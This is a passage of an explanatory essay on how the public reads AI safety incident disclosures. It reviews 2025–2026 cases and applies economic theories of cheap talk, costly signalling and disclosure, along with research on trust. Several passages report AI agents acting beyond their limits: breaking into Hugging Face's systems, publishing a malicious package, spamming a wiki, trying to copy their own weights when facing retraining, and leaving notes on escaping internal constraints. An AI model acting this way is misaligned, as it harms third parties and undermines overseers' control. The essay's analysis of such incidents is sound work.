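# Why AI safety incident disclosures are read as hype, lobbying or cover-ups

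## What an AI incident disclosure is, and the suspicions it meets

An AI incident disclosure is a public account of an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or did something its operators had not allowed. On July 21, 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) announced that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the announcement PR first and "a mea culpa second". *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, instead wanted "far more details".

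### What counts as an incident

The term "AI incident" has no settled definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether to count near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, counts only events that led to harm, and the European Union's AI Act does much the same.

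California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, mostly reserves the term "critical safety incident" for death, injury or catastrophe (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). But the term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

These boundaries affect how people read a disclosure, because a company can often keep quiet about an event that fits no legal category. In September 2026 outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had filled a dormant German wiki with posts. OpenAI had signed an EU code with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the episode fitted neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure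 framework within weeks*. Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required disclosure either, though the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from the company. When publication is voluntary, readers can reasonably ask why a company chose to publish and why it chose that moment.

Disclosures come in four kinds, and outsiders can check some more easily than others.

Some disclosures describe misuse by outsiders. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign that used its model Claude. Companies typically learn of such misuse from their own logs, which few other people can see.

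Others concern a model's own unintended actions. Laboratories usually test risky abilities in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems, but sandboxes can leak. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of the year's incidents, describes hacking exercises in which Anthropic told Claude models in its prompts that they had no internet access when they did. One of the models published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. In cases like this, the owners of affected machines may have their own records.

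Another kind of disclosure reports alarming results from staged tests, in which researchers put a model in an invented situation and record what it does. These results often appear in a system card, the report on a model's abilities, tests and risks that a laboratory publishes with the model. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes one from the card for Claude Opus 4. Testers led the model to expect that a hostile actor would retrain it, and it tried to steal and back up its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody was harmed, and California's deception clause excludes tests of this sort. With staged tests, sceptics also object that the testers devised the situation.

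The last kind is a security breach of a laboratory, such as when a hacker stole details from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. The AI may have done nothing in such a breach, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists security breaches alongside safety incidents and near misses as events that incident reporting should cover. One event can also belong to two kinds. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, was an unintended action for OpenAI and a security breach for Hugging Face.

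### Who discloses, and what they stand to gain

The laboratory usually knows the most about an incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid sorted their record into sixteen entries, nine of which rest solely on a developer's account. By publishing, a laboratory can earn a reputation for candour, draw attention to the power of its product and gain a say in regulation. It can also lose customers and face lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

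A victim wants to warn its users and find the attacker. Hugging Face published five days before OpenAI did, when it did not yet know whose model had broken in. Victims also have an interest in the attacker seeming extraordinary, because that makes an ordinary security flaw look more forgivable, although publishing requires them to admit that someone got in.

Government institutes have no product to sell, but a body set up to look for danger will seem more necessary when it finds some. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, also had reason to be embarrassed in July 2026. Its staff had deliberately given agents internet access, and according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, some aimed at real people, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute published the total number of runs, and its report is the only one in the two researchers'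 record that lets a reader work out how often the behaviour occurred.

The press works from leaks. An insider who talks to a reporter risks losing their job and may have a grudge, while the newspaper gains readers but risks its reputation. Readers sometimes suspect that a leak is advertising, even though the company doesn't control its timing. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. When Platformer's columnist posted about the notes, one reader called the story "basically a marketing pitch" and treated the anonymous sources as part of the pitch.

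Outside researchers sometimes disclose an incident before the company does. A team led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the German wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Such researchers have no model to sell, but they gain recognition from a striking find.

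### The hype reading and criti-hype

People who read a disclosure as hype think the discloser wants to advertise. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* says bluntly that "the paranoia is the marketing." Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* sets out the commercial logic that if AI is immensely powerful, even dangerous, then perhaps only a few companies can build it safely. That claim is useful to tell investors, even though it frightens consumers.

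If a disclosure is hype, the event was smaller, or the model weaker, than the discloser claimed. Outsiders who get hold of the model or the logs should then fail to reproduce the feat, and the report should be vague where a sceptic would most want to check it. Disclosures might also cluster around product launches and funding rounds, but this would be weak evidence because the big laboratories are nearly always launching something or raising money. Axios also gives the innocent explanation, that the executives may simply mean what they say.

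Critics can also spread hype when they accept an industry's boasts about what its technology can do and repeat them as warnings. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He was writing about technology in general, and Vice later applied the term to talk of AI doom.

The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, applied the idea of criti-hype to OpenAI's July disclosure. Klonick argued that people who pictured an unstoppable machine would reach for a kill switch, when the better remedies were dull ones such as audits of testing practices and liability for harm to third parties. Klonick did not think OpenAI had staged anything. The charge of criti-hype is therefore about how an audience responds to a report, and it can apply even when every fact in the report is correct.

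Some critics of AI are uneasy about calling things hype. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* grants that there is plenty of hype but argues that the label "falls woefully short" as a way of understanding what is happening. A reader who has dismissed a warning as marketing has little reason to look at it again.

### The negligence reading

Klonick holds a version of the negligence reading, in which the event was real but shows that people were careless rather than that the machines are powerful. The suspected motive for disclosing it is to shift blame. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, told Straight Arrow that the message was "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model."

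Anyone testing the view that carelessness explains everything would look for safeguards that staff had switched off, a badly configured sandbox, and warnings that nobody followed up. A sharper test is to put a different model in the same conditions, where it should do harm just as often if this view is right. Anthropic tried something close to this after its hacking exercises went wrong. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that when it repeated the exercises, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious incident, did harm in roughly four runs out of five, while newer models did so in roughly three out of ten. The lax setup therefore mattered a good deal, but so did the model being run.

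The same case counts against the assumption that companies always prefer to blame the machine. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). In September it revised that explanation, but the account of what the models had done did not change. A company may well prefer to blame a sloppy set-up, which it can fix cheaply, rather than a faulty product.

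Platformer's columnist, who discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee, thinks bad machines and bad management can both be to blame for an incident. Laboratories can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them. That seems right, so proof that a laboratory was careless does not settle how dangerous its model is.

### The cover-up reading

Readers who suspect a cover-up think the company wants to limit embarrassment and liability. Unlike those who suspect hype, they believe the truth is worse than the published account. The event may have begun earlier or done more damage than disclosed, or it may have been no surprise to senior people. If they are right, one would expect long gaps between discovery and notification, silence about the decisions that let the event happen, and new, mostly unflattering facts coming from outsiders. Some have read the wiki episode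 this way because, as The Next Web noted, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks.

Revisions are harder to interpret. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that the public account of that break-in changed because the evidence changed. Investigators who keep looking tend to find more, so an honest first report will often be too mild, and later corrections that all make the incident look worse are weak evidence of a cover-up. What the company knew on the day it published is much better evidence, but usually only internal records or a leak will show it.

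Gaps in a report can also be lawful, though they can still hide something. California lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security if they describe and justify the redactions, and it exempts incident reports to the state from its public records law.

### The lobbying reading and regulatory capture

The lobbying suspicion is that a company discloses incidents to get rules that favour it or hurt its rivals. This can be so even if every report is true, because a company with many incidents to choose from could publish only those that support its preferred bill. The signs are a policy request in or near the report, the same request in the company's lobbying, and proposed duties that the company already meets and smaller rivals could not afford. Legislation that follows a disclosure is poor evidence by itself. Klonick observed that neither OpenAI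 nor Hugging Face called for regulation in July 2026, yet members of Congress unveiled a bill within days.

The lobbying reading draws on the idea of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. The idea is usually traced to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase. Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit. Cash subsidies attract newcomers who then share them, so he expected an industry with political power to prefer a rule that keeps newcomers out.

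One of Stigler's examples is a limit on truck cargo. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds, a distinction with no obvious benefit for the roads.

Stigler's account does not fully fit the usual complaint about AI, because captured rules need not favour the largest firms. He thought small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market, and the American oil import quotas of 1959 gave the smallest refineries the largest shares relative to their size.

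He also told researchers to infer the purpose of a law from its effects. But nearly every law makes somebody richer, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence and argument could defeat, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reads one of their footnotes as admitting that probably no case meets the test without controversy.

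They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholesale replacement, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces a rule's benefit without eliminating it. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of American drug approval in Conversable Economist (2022). The requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective may protect patients on balance, even though large firms can bear its cost far more easily than small ones. A rule on AI could work the same way, so proof that a company wanted to lobby would not settle whether the incident happened or whether the rule is a good one.

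### Testing motive and accuracy separately

The same separation applies to the other readings. Hutchins and Toner could both have been right about OpenAI, because a company can overstate how clever its model was and also say too little about how its staff let the model out.

Readers can judge a discloser's motive by looking at what it gained, what it asked for, when it published and what it left out. Checking whether the disclosure is accurate requires records held by others, repeated tests or outside investigators. On August 26, 2026, two independent research firms published reports on the Hugging Face break-in alongside OpenAI's own (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Such reports can confirm or correct a company's facts without anyone having to decide why the company published them.

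An accurate disclosure has to be right about both what happened and why, and Lemieux and Abouzeid graded the two separately. They had high confidence that an AI agent had carried out the actions in thirteen of their sixteen entries, but high confidence in the explanation for only one, an academic experiment on pricing. Sceptics therefore have much more reason to question a company's explanation of an incident than its account of what happened.

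A suspicion about motive is still useful because it helps a reader decide what to check first. A reader who suspects advertising should start with the claims about the model's abilities, and one who suspects a cover-up should start with the dates.

| Made public | Discloser | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Decision to withhold the full GPT-2 text generator for fear of misuse |
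| July 2024 | Press | Theft in 2023 of details from OpenAI's internal messages |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 system card, with staged-test results |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Espionage campaign that used Claude |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability |
| July 16, 2026 | Hugging Face | Break-in by AI agents of unknown origin |
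| July 21, 2026 | OpenAI | Its own models' role in the Hugging Face break-in |
| July 30, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude models' access to real systems during hacking exercises |
| August 26, 2026 | OpenAI and two outside research firms | Technical reports on the Hugging Face break-in |
| September 4, 2026 | Nightingale Collective and colleagues | OpenAI agents' posts on a German wiki |
| September 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Revised explanation of the hacking-exercise incidents |
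| By the end of September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Agents' unsanctioned actions in its July tests |

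## What theory says a report from an interested party can prove

Every AI laboratory that reports an incident has a stake in how people interpret the report. Economists have studied this situation since the 1970s, usually by assuming a rational listener who knows roughly what the speaker stands to gain and allows for it. This listener asks how much more likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false.

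Suppose 20% of AI incidents are severe and the rest are minor. A laboratory calls its incident "unprecedented" in 90% of severe cases, but also in 60% of minor ones, because the word attracts attention. Out of 100 incidents, it uses the word for 18 of the 20 severe ones and 48 of the 80 minor ones. Since 18 of these 66 incidents are severe, a listener who hears "unprecedented" should put the chance of severity at about 27%, only seven percentage points higher than before the announcement.

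Now suppose that outside investigators will check the claim, and that fear of embarrassment cuts the share of minor incidents the laboratory calls "unprecedented" from 60% to 10%. It now uses the word for only 8 minor incidents, so the chance that an incident described this way is severe rises to 18/26, or 69%. The laboratory describes severe incidents as before, so the word is better evidence only because the laboratory now seldom uses it when it is untrue.

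### Cheap talk

A claim is cheap talk if lying is no harder for the speaker than telling the truth and carries no extra penalty. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who doesn't. The employer can offer her a demanding job or an easy one. If high ability would make the easy job boring and low ability would make the demanding job overwhelming, Sally has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor her work, Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would then claim to be able either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

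Most speakers fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker and a listener whose interests are similar but not identical. In the model, the speaker in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the report can be more informative when their interests are closer.

Suppose an incident is equally likely to have any severity score from 0 to 100, and a laboratory always wants people to think its incident was 10 points worse than it was. An exact score from the laboratory would be useless, because if listeners believed it, the laboratory would add 10 points, and if they subtracted 10 to compensate, it would add 20.

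Two vague words can still convey truthful information. Suppose "minor" means a score below 30 and "serious" means one above. Listeners guess the middle of each range, which is 15 for "minor" and 65 for "serious". A laboratory whose incident scored 20 would like them to guess 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, its best choice is to truthfully say "minor". At a score of exactly 30, it would like them to guess 40. The boundary falls there because 40 is halfway between 15 and 65.

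In this example, the boundary is 50 minus twice the exaggeration the laboratory wants. If it wants 20 extra points, it calls everything above 10 serious. If it wants 25, the boundary is zero, and listeners learn nothing from the word.

This suggests a milder version of the hype reading. A laboratory that tends to exaggerate doesn't fool listeners who know its habits, but they can no longer tell an incident that scored 35 from one that scored 95. This also hurts the laboratory when it has a real disaster to report, because it can't convey that the disaster is worse than a lesser incident.

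Listeners can also make communication fail. Farrell and Rabin point out that treating cheap talk as meaningless is always consistent with rationality. If an employer ignores everything a worker says, the worker may as well babble, and then the employer is right to ignore it. They think this outcome is absurd when the two sides' interests agree, because people normally start from the usual meaning of words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Such a breakdown is less far-fetched for AI incidents. If an audience dismisses every report as marketing, laboratories have little reason to word their reports carefully.

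### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines how employers can learn about applicants' ability when they can't rely on what applicants say. Employers can judge ability by education if education costs abler people less. In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 and abler workers produce 2, regardless of education. Each unit of education costs less able workers 1 and abler workers 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

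For the less able, the education raises pay by 1 and costs *y*, so they won't get it if *y* is greater than 1. The able get the same raise at a cost of *y*/2, so they will get the education if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore sorts the two groups perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that says its new model is dangerous and delays the release. The laboratory loses sales whether or not the danger is real, but if it is real, the delay also spares the laboratory accidents and lawsuits, and so costs it less overall. A long enough delay would therefore be worthwhile only for a laboratory that believed its own warning. The reasoning fails if the model wasn't ready anyway, because the delay then costs nothing. Even a fully convincing delay shows only what the laboratory believes, which may be wrong.

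Spending a lot of money does not by itself make a claim credible. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts Spence's kind of signal with "burned money", an expense that is the same whether or not the claim is true. A ten-million-dollar safety campaign is an example, because it costs the same even if the laboratory invented the danger. Listeners can learn from such spending only if the laboratory gains more from being believed when its claim is true than when it is false.

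Spence also noted that signalling costs serve the same purpose as reputation does for people who are more prominent in their markets. Job seekers enter the market too seldom to build a reputation, but the big laboratories publish reports repeatedly. If a laboratory exaggerates in one report, people may discount its next one, so even its unverified statements carry some risk for it. This works only if somebody discovers the exaggeration.

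### When silence is bad news

Listeners also have to interpret silence. Grossman argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) that buyers should assume the worst when a seller that can prove what it knows stays silent.

In one of Grossman's examples, a seller offers boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak up, and so on down to the empty box. Economists call this unraveling. It applies to vague statements too. If a seller promises "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Likewise, when a laboratory that wants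 to look careful says that an incident affected "fewer than 100" customers, readers should assume that it affected 99.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Milgrom also showed that if the buyer has time for only some of the data, the salesman presents the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a laboratory chose three incidents from many to publish in support of a bill, a reader could likewise assume that the others support it no better than the weakest of the three.

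Unraveling needs strong assumptions. Outsiders must be able to verify the seller's statements easily. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily check because "best" is too vague. "Unprecedented" is also too vague, but outsiders may be able to check how many machines installed a malicious package. Disclosure must also cost nothing, and buyers must know that the seller knows the truth. Milgrom acknowledged that the model in effect assumes that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

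### Dye's correction

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives two theories of why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not harm the firm's future earnings. One drops the assumption that outsiders know whether the firm has any information. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) explains that a firm with no information can't prove that it has none, so an informed firm can pretend to be uninformed and withhold bad news.

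The apples show how much difference this makes. Let every number from 0 to 100 be equally likely, and let *q* be the chance that the seller never counted them. Sellers who haven't counted must stay silent, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. A seller who has counted and found only a few apples now does better by hiding among them. If *t* is the number of apples below which informed sellers stay silent, a formula that Bertomeu and colleagues discuss reduces in this case to:

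*q*(50 − *t*) = (1 − *q*)*t*²/200

If there is a 10% chance that the seller hasn't counted, *t* is about 24, and at 50% it is about 41. Even a 10% chance therefore lets nearly a quarter of informed sellers hide what they know.

A cost of disclosure has a similar effect. If speaking up costs the seller as much as 10 apples are worth, and every seller has counted, those with fewer than 20 stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues include in such costs the risk of litigation and of trouble with regulators, competitors or employees. They assume that each firm knows its own costs while outsiders can only guess at them, so silence may mean that a firm has bad news or only that it fears a lawsuit. Costs can also be negative, for instance when a firm would face a penalty for keeping quiet, so their model can explain why some firms volunteer bad news. When they fitted it to managers' earnings forecasts,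 they found many negative surprises, which the classic models would rule out. A laboratory that discloses an incident may likewise just expect that silence would hurt it more.

### What a silent laboratory may be hiding

The good news a laboratory would most like to prove is that it had no incident. Suppose a laboratory has a 30% chance of a serious incident in a given year, detects half of such incidents, and conceals half of those it detects. Out of 1,000 such laboratories, 300 have a serious incident, 150 of them know about it, and 75 announce it. The other 925 are silent. Of these, 700 had no incident, 150 had one and missed it, and 75 are hiding one. A listener who hears nothing should lower the estimated chance of a serious incident from 30% to 225/925, or about 24%.

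In Grossman's apple market silence was terrible news, but here it is mildly good news, because a laboratory with a clean record cannot prove that it has one. If laboratories could open complete logs to an auditor, those with clean records would do so, and outsiders would rightly suspect any that refused. Even if laboratories announced every incident they detected, silence would not prove a clean record. Of the 850 silent laboratories, 150 would have missed an incident, so the estimated chance that a silent laboratory had an incident would still be 18%.

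The same numbers also help in judging an alleged cover-up. Suppose an outsider finds a serious incident that the laboratory never announced. Of the 225 silent laboratories that had an incident, only 75 knew about it. If outsiders are equally likely to find any of these incidents, the chance that this laboratory was hiding something is one in three. But if laboratories detected 90% of serious incidents and still concealed half of those, 135 would be hiding an incident and 30 would have missed one, so the chance of concealment would be 82%. Anyone who alleges a cover-up should therefore find out what the laboratory's monitoring could have detected.

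A laboratory can also choose how much it detects. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies speakers who privately decide how much to learn before they speak. A laboratory that fears its logs might contain evidence of an incident could keep few logs and then truthfully say it had no record of one.

Disclosure also depends on how listeners interpret silence. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* models a stock market in which investors interpret silence too favorably, and finds that companies then disclose less because they feel less pressure to. If the public assumed that every quiet laboratory was safe, it would reward the 75 in the example that were hiding something.

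### A laboratory's many audiences

In the models so far, the speaker has one listener and one aim. A laboratory has several audiences, and each gives it reasons both to emphasize an incident and to downplay it.

| Audience | Reasons to make an incident sound grave | Reasons to make it sound slight |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | A model that can do great damage may look like a valuable product | Poor control suggests lawsuits, delays and lost customers |
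| Customers | Buyers of security tools may want a model that can break into networks | Few firms want an agent that might break into theirs |
| Regulators | Alarm can help to win rules that the laboratory already meets | Alarm can also bring inspections, fines and limits on releases |
| Courts | If nobody could have foreseen what the model did, the laboratory looks less negligent | Admissions help people who sue, and make a second incident harder to excuse |
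| Staff | Employees who worry about safety want candour and may leak if they don't get it | Managers want to protect morale and the people who made the mistake |

Investors want to know how capable the model was, while a court would ask how careful the staff were. A laboratory can try to please both by describing the model's ingenuity at length and barely mentioning the badly configured server that let it out. Critics can then fairly accuse the laboratory of both hype and a cover-up in the same statement.

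Silence is also harder to interpret when it is unclear which audience matters most. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021), a seller may profit or lose from a sale, and the buyer doesn't know which. Sellers who would profit reveal only good news about the product, and those who would lose reveal only bad news. When a seller is silent, the buyer can't tell which kind of news it is hiding. Similarly, when an AI laboratory is silent, people who think danger attracts customers may suspect it of hiding a dull test result, while people who think danger scares customers away may suspect it of hiding a disaster.

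Being tempted to mislead two audiences in opposite directions can sometimes keep a speaker honest. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) give the example of a firm that wants to look profitable to rating agencies, to get a high bond rating, and poor to its union, to keep wage demands low. Neither audience could believe what the firm told it in private, but a public statement may be credible because any lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other.

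This works only if the truth affects what the laboratory gains. Suppose it gains 3 with investors by calling an incident severe if the incident was severe, but only 2 if it was minor, because investors eventually learn more. Likewise, it gains 3 with regulators by calling the incident minor if that is true, but only 2 if it is false. In private, the laboratory would tell investors that every incident was severe and regulators that every incident was minor. If it must make one public statement, it does best by telling the truth, which gains 3 rather than 2. But if calling an incident severe always gained 3 with investors and calling it minor always gained 2 with regulators, the laboratory would call every incident severe.

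A second audience can also make a report less informative. Farrell and Gibbons show that a speaker who would be honest with one listener in private may stop being credible once another is listening. They suggest letters of recommendation as an example, since a writer may be less frank if the candidate will read the letter. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that a speaker who can certify its statements may reveal everything to each audience in private but withhold something in public. A regulator that can check documents may therefore learn more from a confidential report than the public learns from a press release, which is an argument for the kind of confidentiality California gives incident reports.

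### Bootleggers and Baptists

People who read a disclosure as lobbying often point out that the company would profit from the rules it recommends. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why a profitable rule may also have sincere supporters. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, used the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. The bootleggers' profits don't make the Baptists less sincere, and they aren't evidence about whether Sunday drinking is harmful.

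Yandle thought that successful regulation typically needs both groups. His 1999 sequel, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, argued that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough on its own. If so, most lasting regulations will have some supporters who profit from them.

The details of a rule are more telling. Bootleggers would not support a ban on Sunday drinking itself, because they want less competition, not less drinking. Yandle's leading example from the 1970s was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States and most environmental groups celebrated. A law meant only to clean the air could have limited emissions and let each plant choose how to comply. Similarly, one could ask whether a safety advocate with no stake in the AI industry would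 have drafted an AI bill with the same thresholds and exemptions.

Yandle's account of the northern spotted owl shows that profits from a regulation provide little evidence about the underlying danger. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared and its profit for one quarter rose 81% to $86.6 million. Finding out whether the owl needed protection would require studying the owls, not the company's profits.

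One organisation can also contain both groups. Yandle remarked that in the politics of the Kyoto climate agreement, the bootleggers turned up "in Baptist costumes". A laboratory may employ safety researchers who are frightened by what they found and lobbyists who welcome the finding. Both could approve the same disclosure, so there may be no single answer to whether the company is sincere.

### "They gain from it, so it is false"

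A laboratory's strong motive to exaggerate can make its claim worthless as evidence without making the claim less likely to be true. Many suspicious readers miss this and conclude that a claim is false because the laboratory gains from it. Suppose a laboratory likes publicity so much that it calls 90% of minor incidents "unprecedented", as well as 90% of severe ones. A reader who gave an incident a 20% chance of being severe before the announcement should keep that estimate afterward. The estimate should not fall below 20%, because the laboratory is no more likely to use the word when it is false than when it is true.

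The exception is a laboratory that tends to avoid dramatic language when a severe incident frightens its lawyers. It might use such language in only 30% of severe cases but 60% of minor ones. Hearing "unprecedented" should then lower the estimated chance that the incident is severe to about 11%. A laboratory could behave this way, since courts and regulators punish severe incidents most. But a sceptic who relies on this exception needs some evidence that the laboratory becomes quieter as incidents get worse. Showing that it enjoys publicity isn't enough, because a true claim would bring publicity too.

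An interested party's report also does not weaken evidence from other sources. If a victim's logs have already persuaded a reader that an incident was probably severe, a boastful press release from the laboratory is no reason to change their mind.

The opposite inference, that a damaging admission must be true, is usually safer because few speakers invent facts that hurt them. But it is weaker when the speaker might otherwise have had to admit something worse. Anthropic at first mostly blamed the harness for its July 2026 incidents. That explanation deserved less trust than a plain confession because blaming the model would arguably have hurt the company more.

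## What surveys and field studies show about whom people trust

Most people who read about an AI incident, unlike the listeners in economic models, know little about the company's incentives, so they rely on what they already think of the company or of companies in general. Psychologists and sociologists have studied such judgments for decades, mainly for nuclear power, chemicals and food.

### Trust asymmetry

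*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argues that people build trust slowly but can lose it after "a single mishap or mistake", a pattern known as trust asymmetry. In the study behind this claim, 103 students read 45 short news items about a fictitious nuclear power plant and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. They treated each item as the only news they had, according to the study's data record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). Some items came in pairs, such as one in which the plant kept good records of its operations and fuel shipments and one in which it kept poor records.

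Slovic at first reported only how many students chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, went back to all the ratings, which ran from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07.

The ranking of the items is more relevant to incident reports than the averages are. Falsified records damaged trust the most, and lying to the government and covering up a problem did nearly as much damage. Among the 26 pieces of good news, the most reassuring was a local board with the authority to close the plant. The absence of any evidence that managers withheld information ranked third from last, just ahead of obeying regulations and giving to local charities.

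Slovic thought bad news had more effect than good news partly because it tends to be specific. An accident or a lie is a distinct event, while a plant running safely for another day is not. Similarly, there is no distinct event when an AI laboratory's models stay in their sandboxes.

### Prior attitudes

Nuclear power was already unpopular, so the students may have believed what fitted their opinion of it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested this explanation by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall. But people with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events to suit those views, which explained much of the difference. Bad news had more effect in its own right only among people with intermediate attitudes.

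Eiser and White report a test in which researchers wrote six good and six bad events. They told participants that these same events had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news outweighed good news for nuclear power, while the reverse was true for pharmaceuticals.

Studies of real events also suggest that trust is less fragile than Slovic feared. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed the same people about nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and again afterwards. Opinion had moved only modestly against nuclear power, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* found that public trust in Britain fell between 1996 and 1999, during a run of bad publicity, and then rose sharply by 2002, which would be hard to explain if trust always returned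 slowly.

However, Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, still found the asymmetry among 393 student nurses asked about risks at work. Together, these studies suggest that bad news usually damages trust more than good news builds it, but does much less damage to an institution that people already like.

### Mistakes that managers admit

Eiser and White also asked whether people distinguish between kinds of mistake. A manager judging whether a situation is dangerous can be right by spotting a real danger or correctly giving the all-clear, or wrong by raising a false alarm or missing a real danger. Eiser and White wrote two versions of each outcome at a nuclear plant, one in which managers told the public and one in which they did not, and asked participants how each of the eight versions would change their trust.

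Trust rose when managers disclosed a real danger, and slightly more when they disclosed a false alarm. In one false alarm, managers shut the plant and warned residents because of a faulty warning system. Trust fell badly only when managers missed a danger and concealed it. It fell much less when they issued a statement admitting that they had wrongly ignored a corroding tank, which then released toxic material.

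These results suggest that an AI laboratory could report an incident that later proves trivial without losing much trust. But Eiser and White called their findings preliminary, and each participant judged isolated events. Eiser and White expected that people would not tolerate repeated false alarms, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. A laboratory that issues a warning with every new model is closer to that case than to the isolated events in the study. A sceptic may also think that a laboratory gains from frightening people, whereas the plant's managers gained nothing by frightening the neighbours.

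### The social amplification of risk

Few people read an incident report itself; most read an article about it or hear about it from a friend. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out a framework for what happens as information about a risk is passed on, to explain why events that do little physical harm sometimes cause an enormous public reaction. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone, but it devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power.

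The framework borrows from communications theory, in which "amplification" covers weakening a signal as well as strengthening it. It has two main stages.

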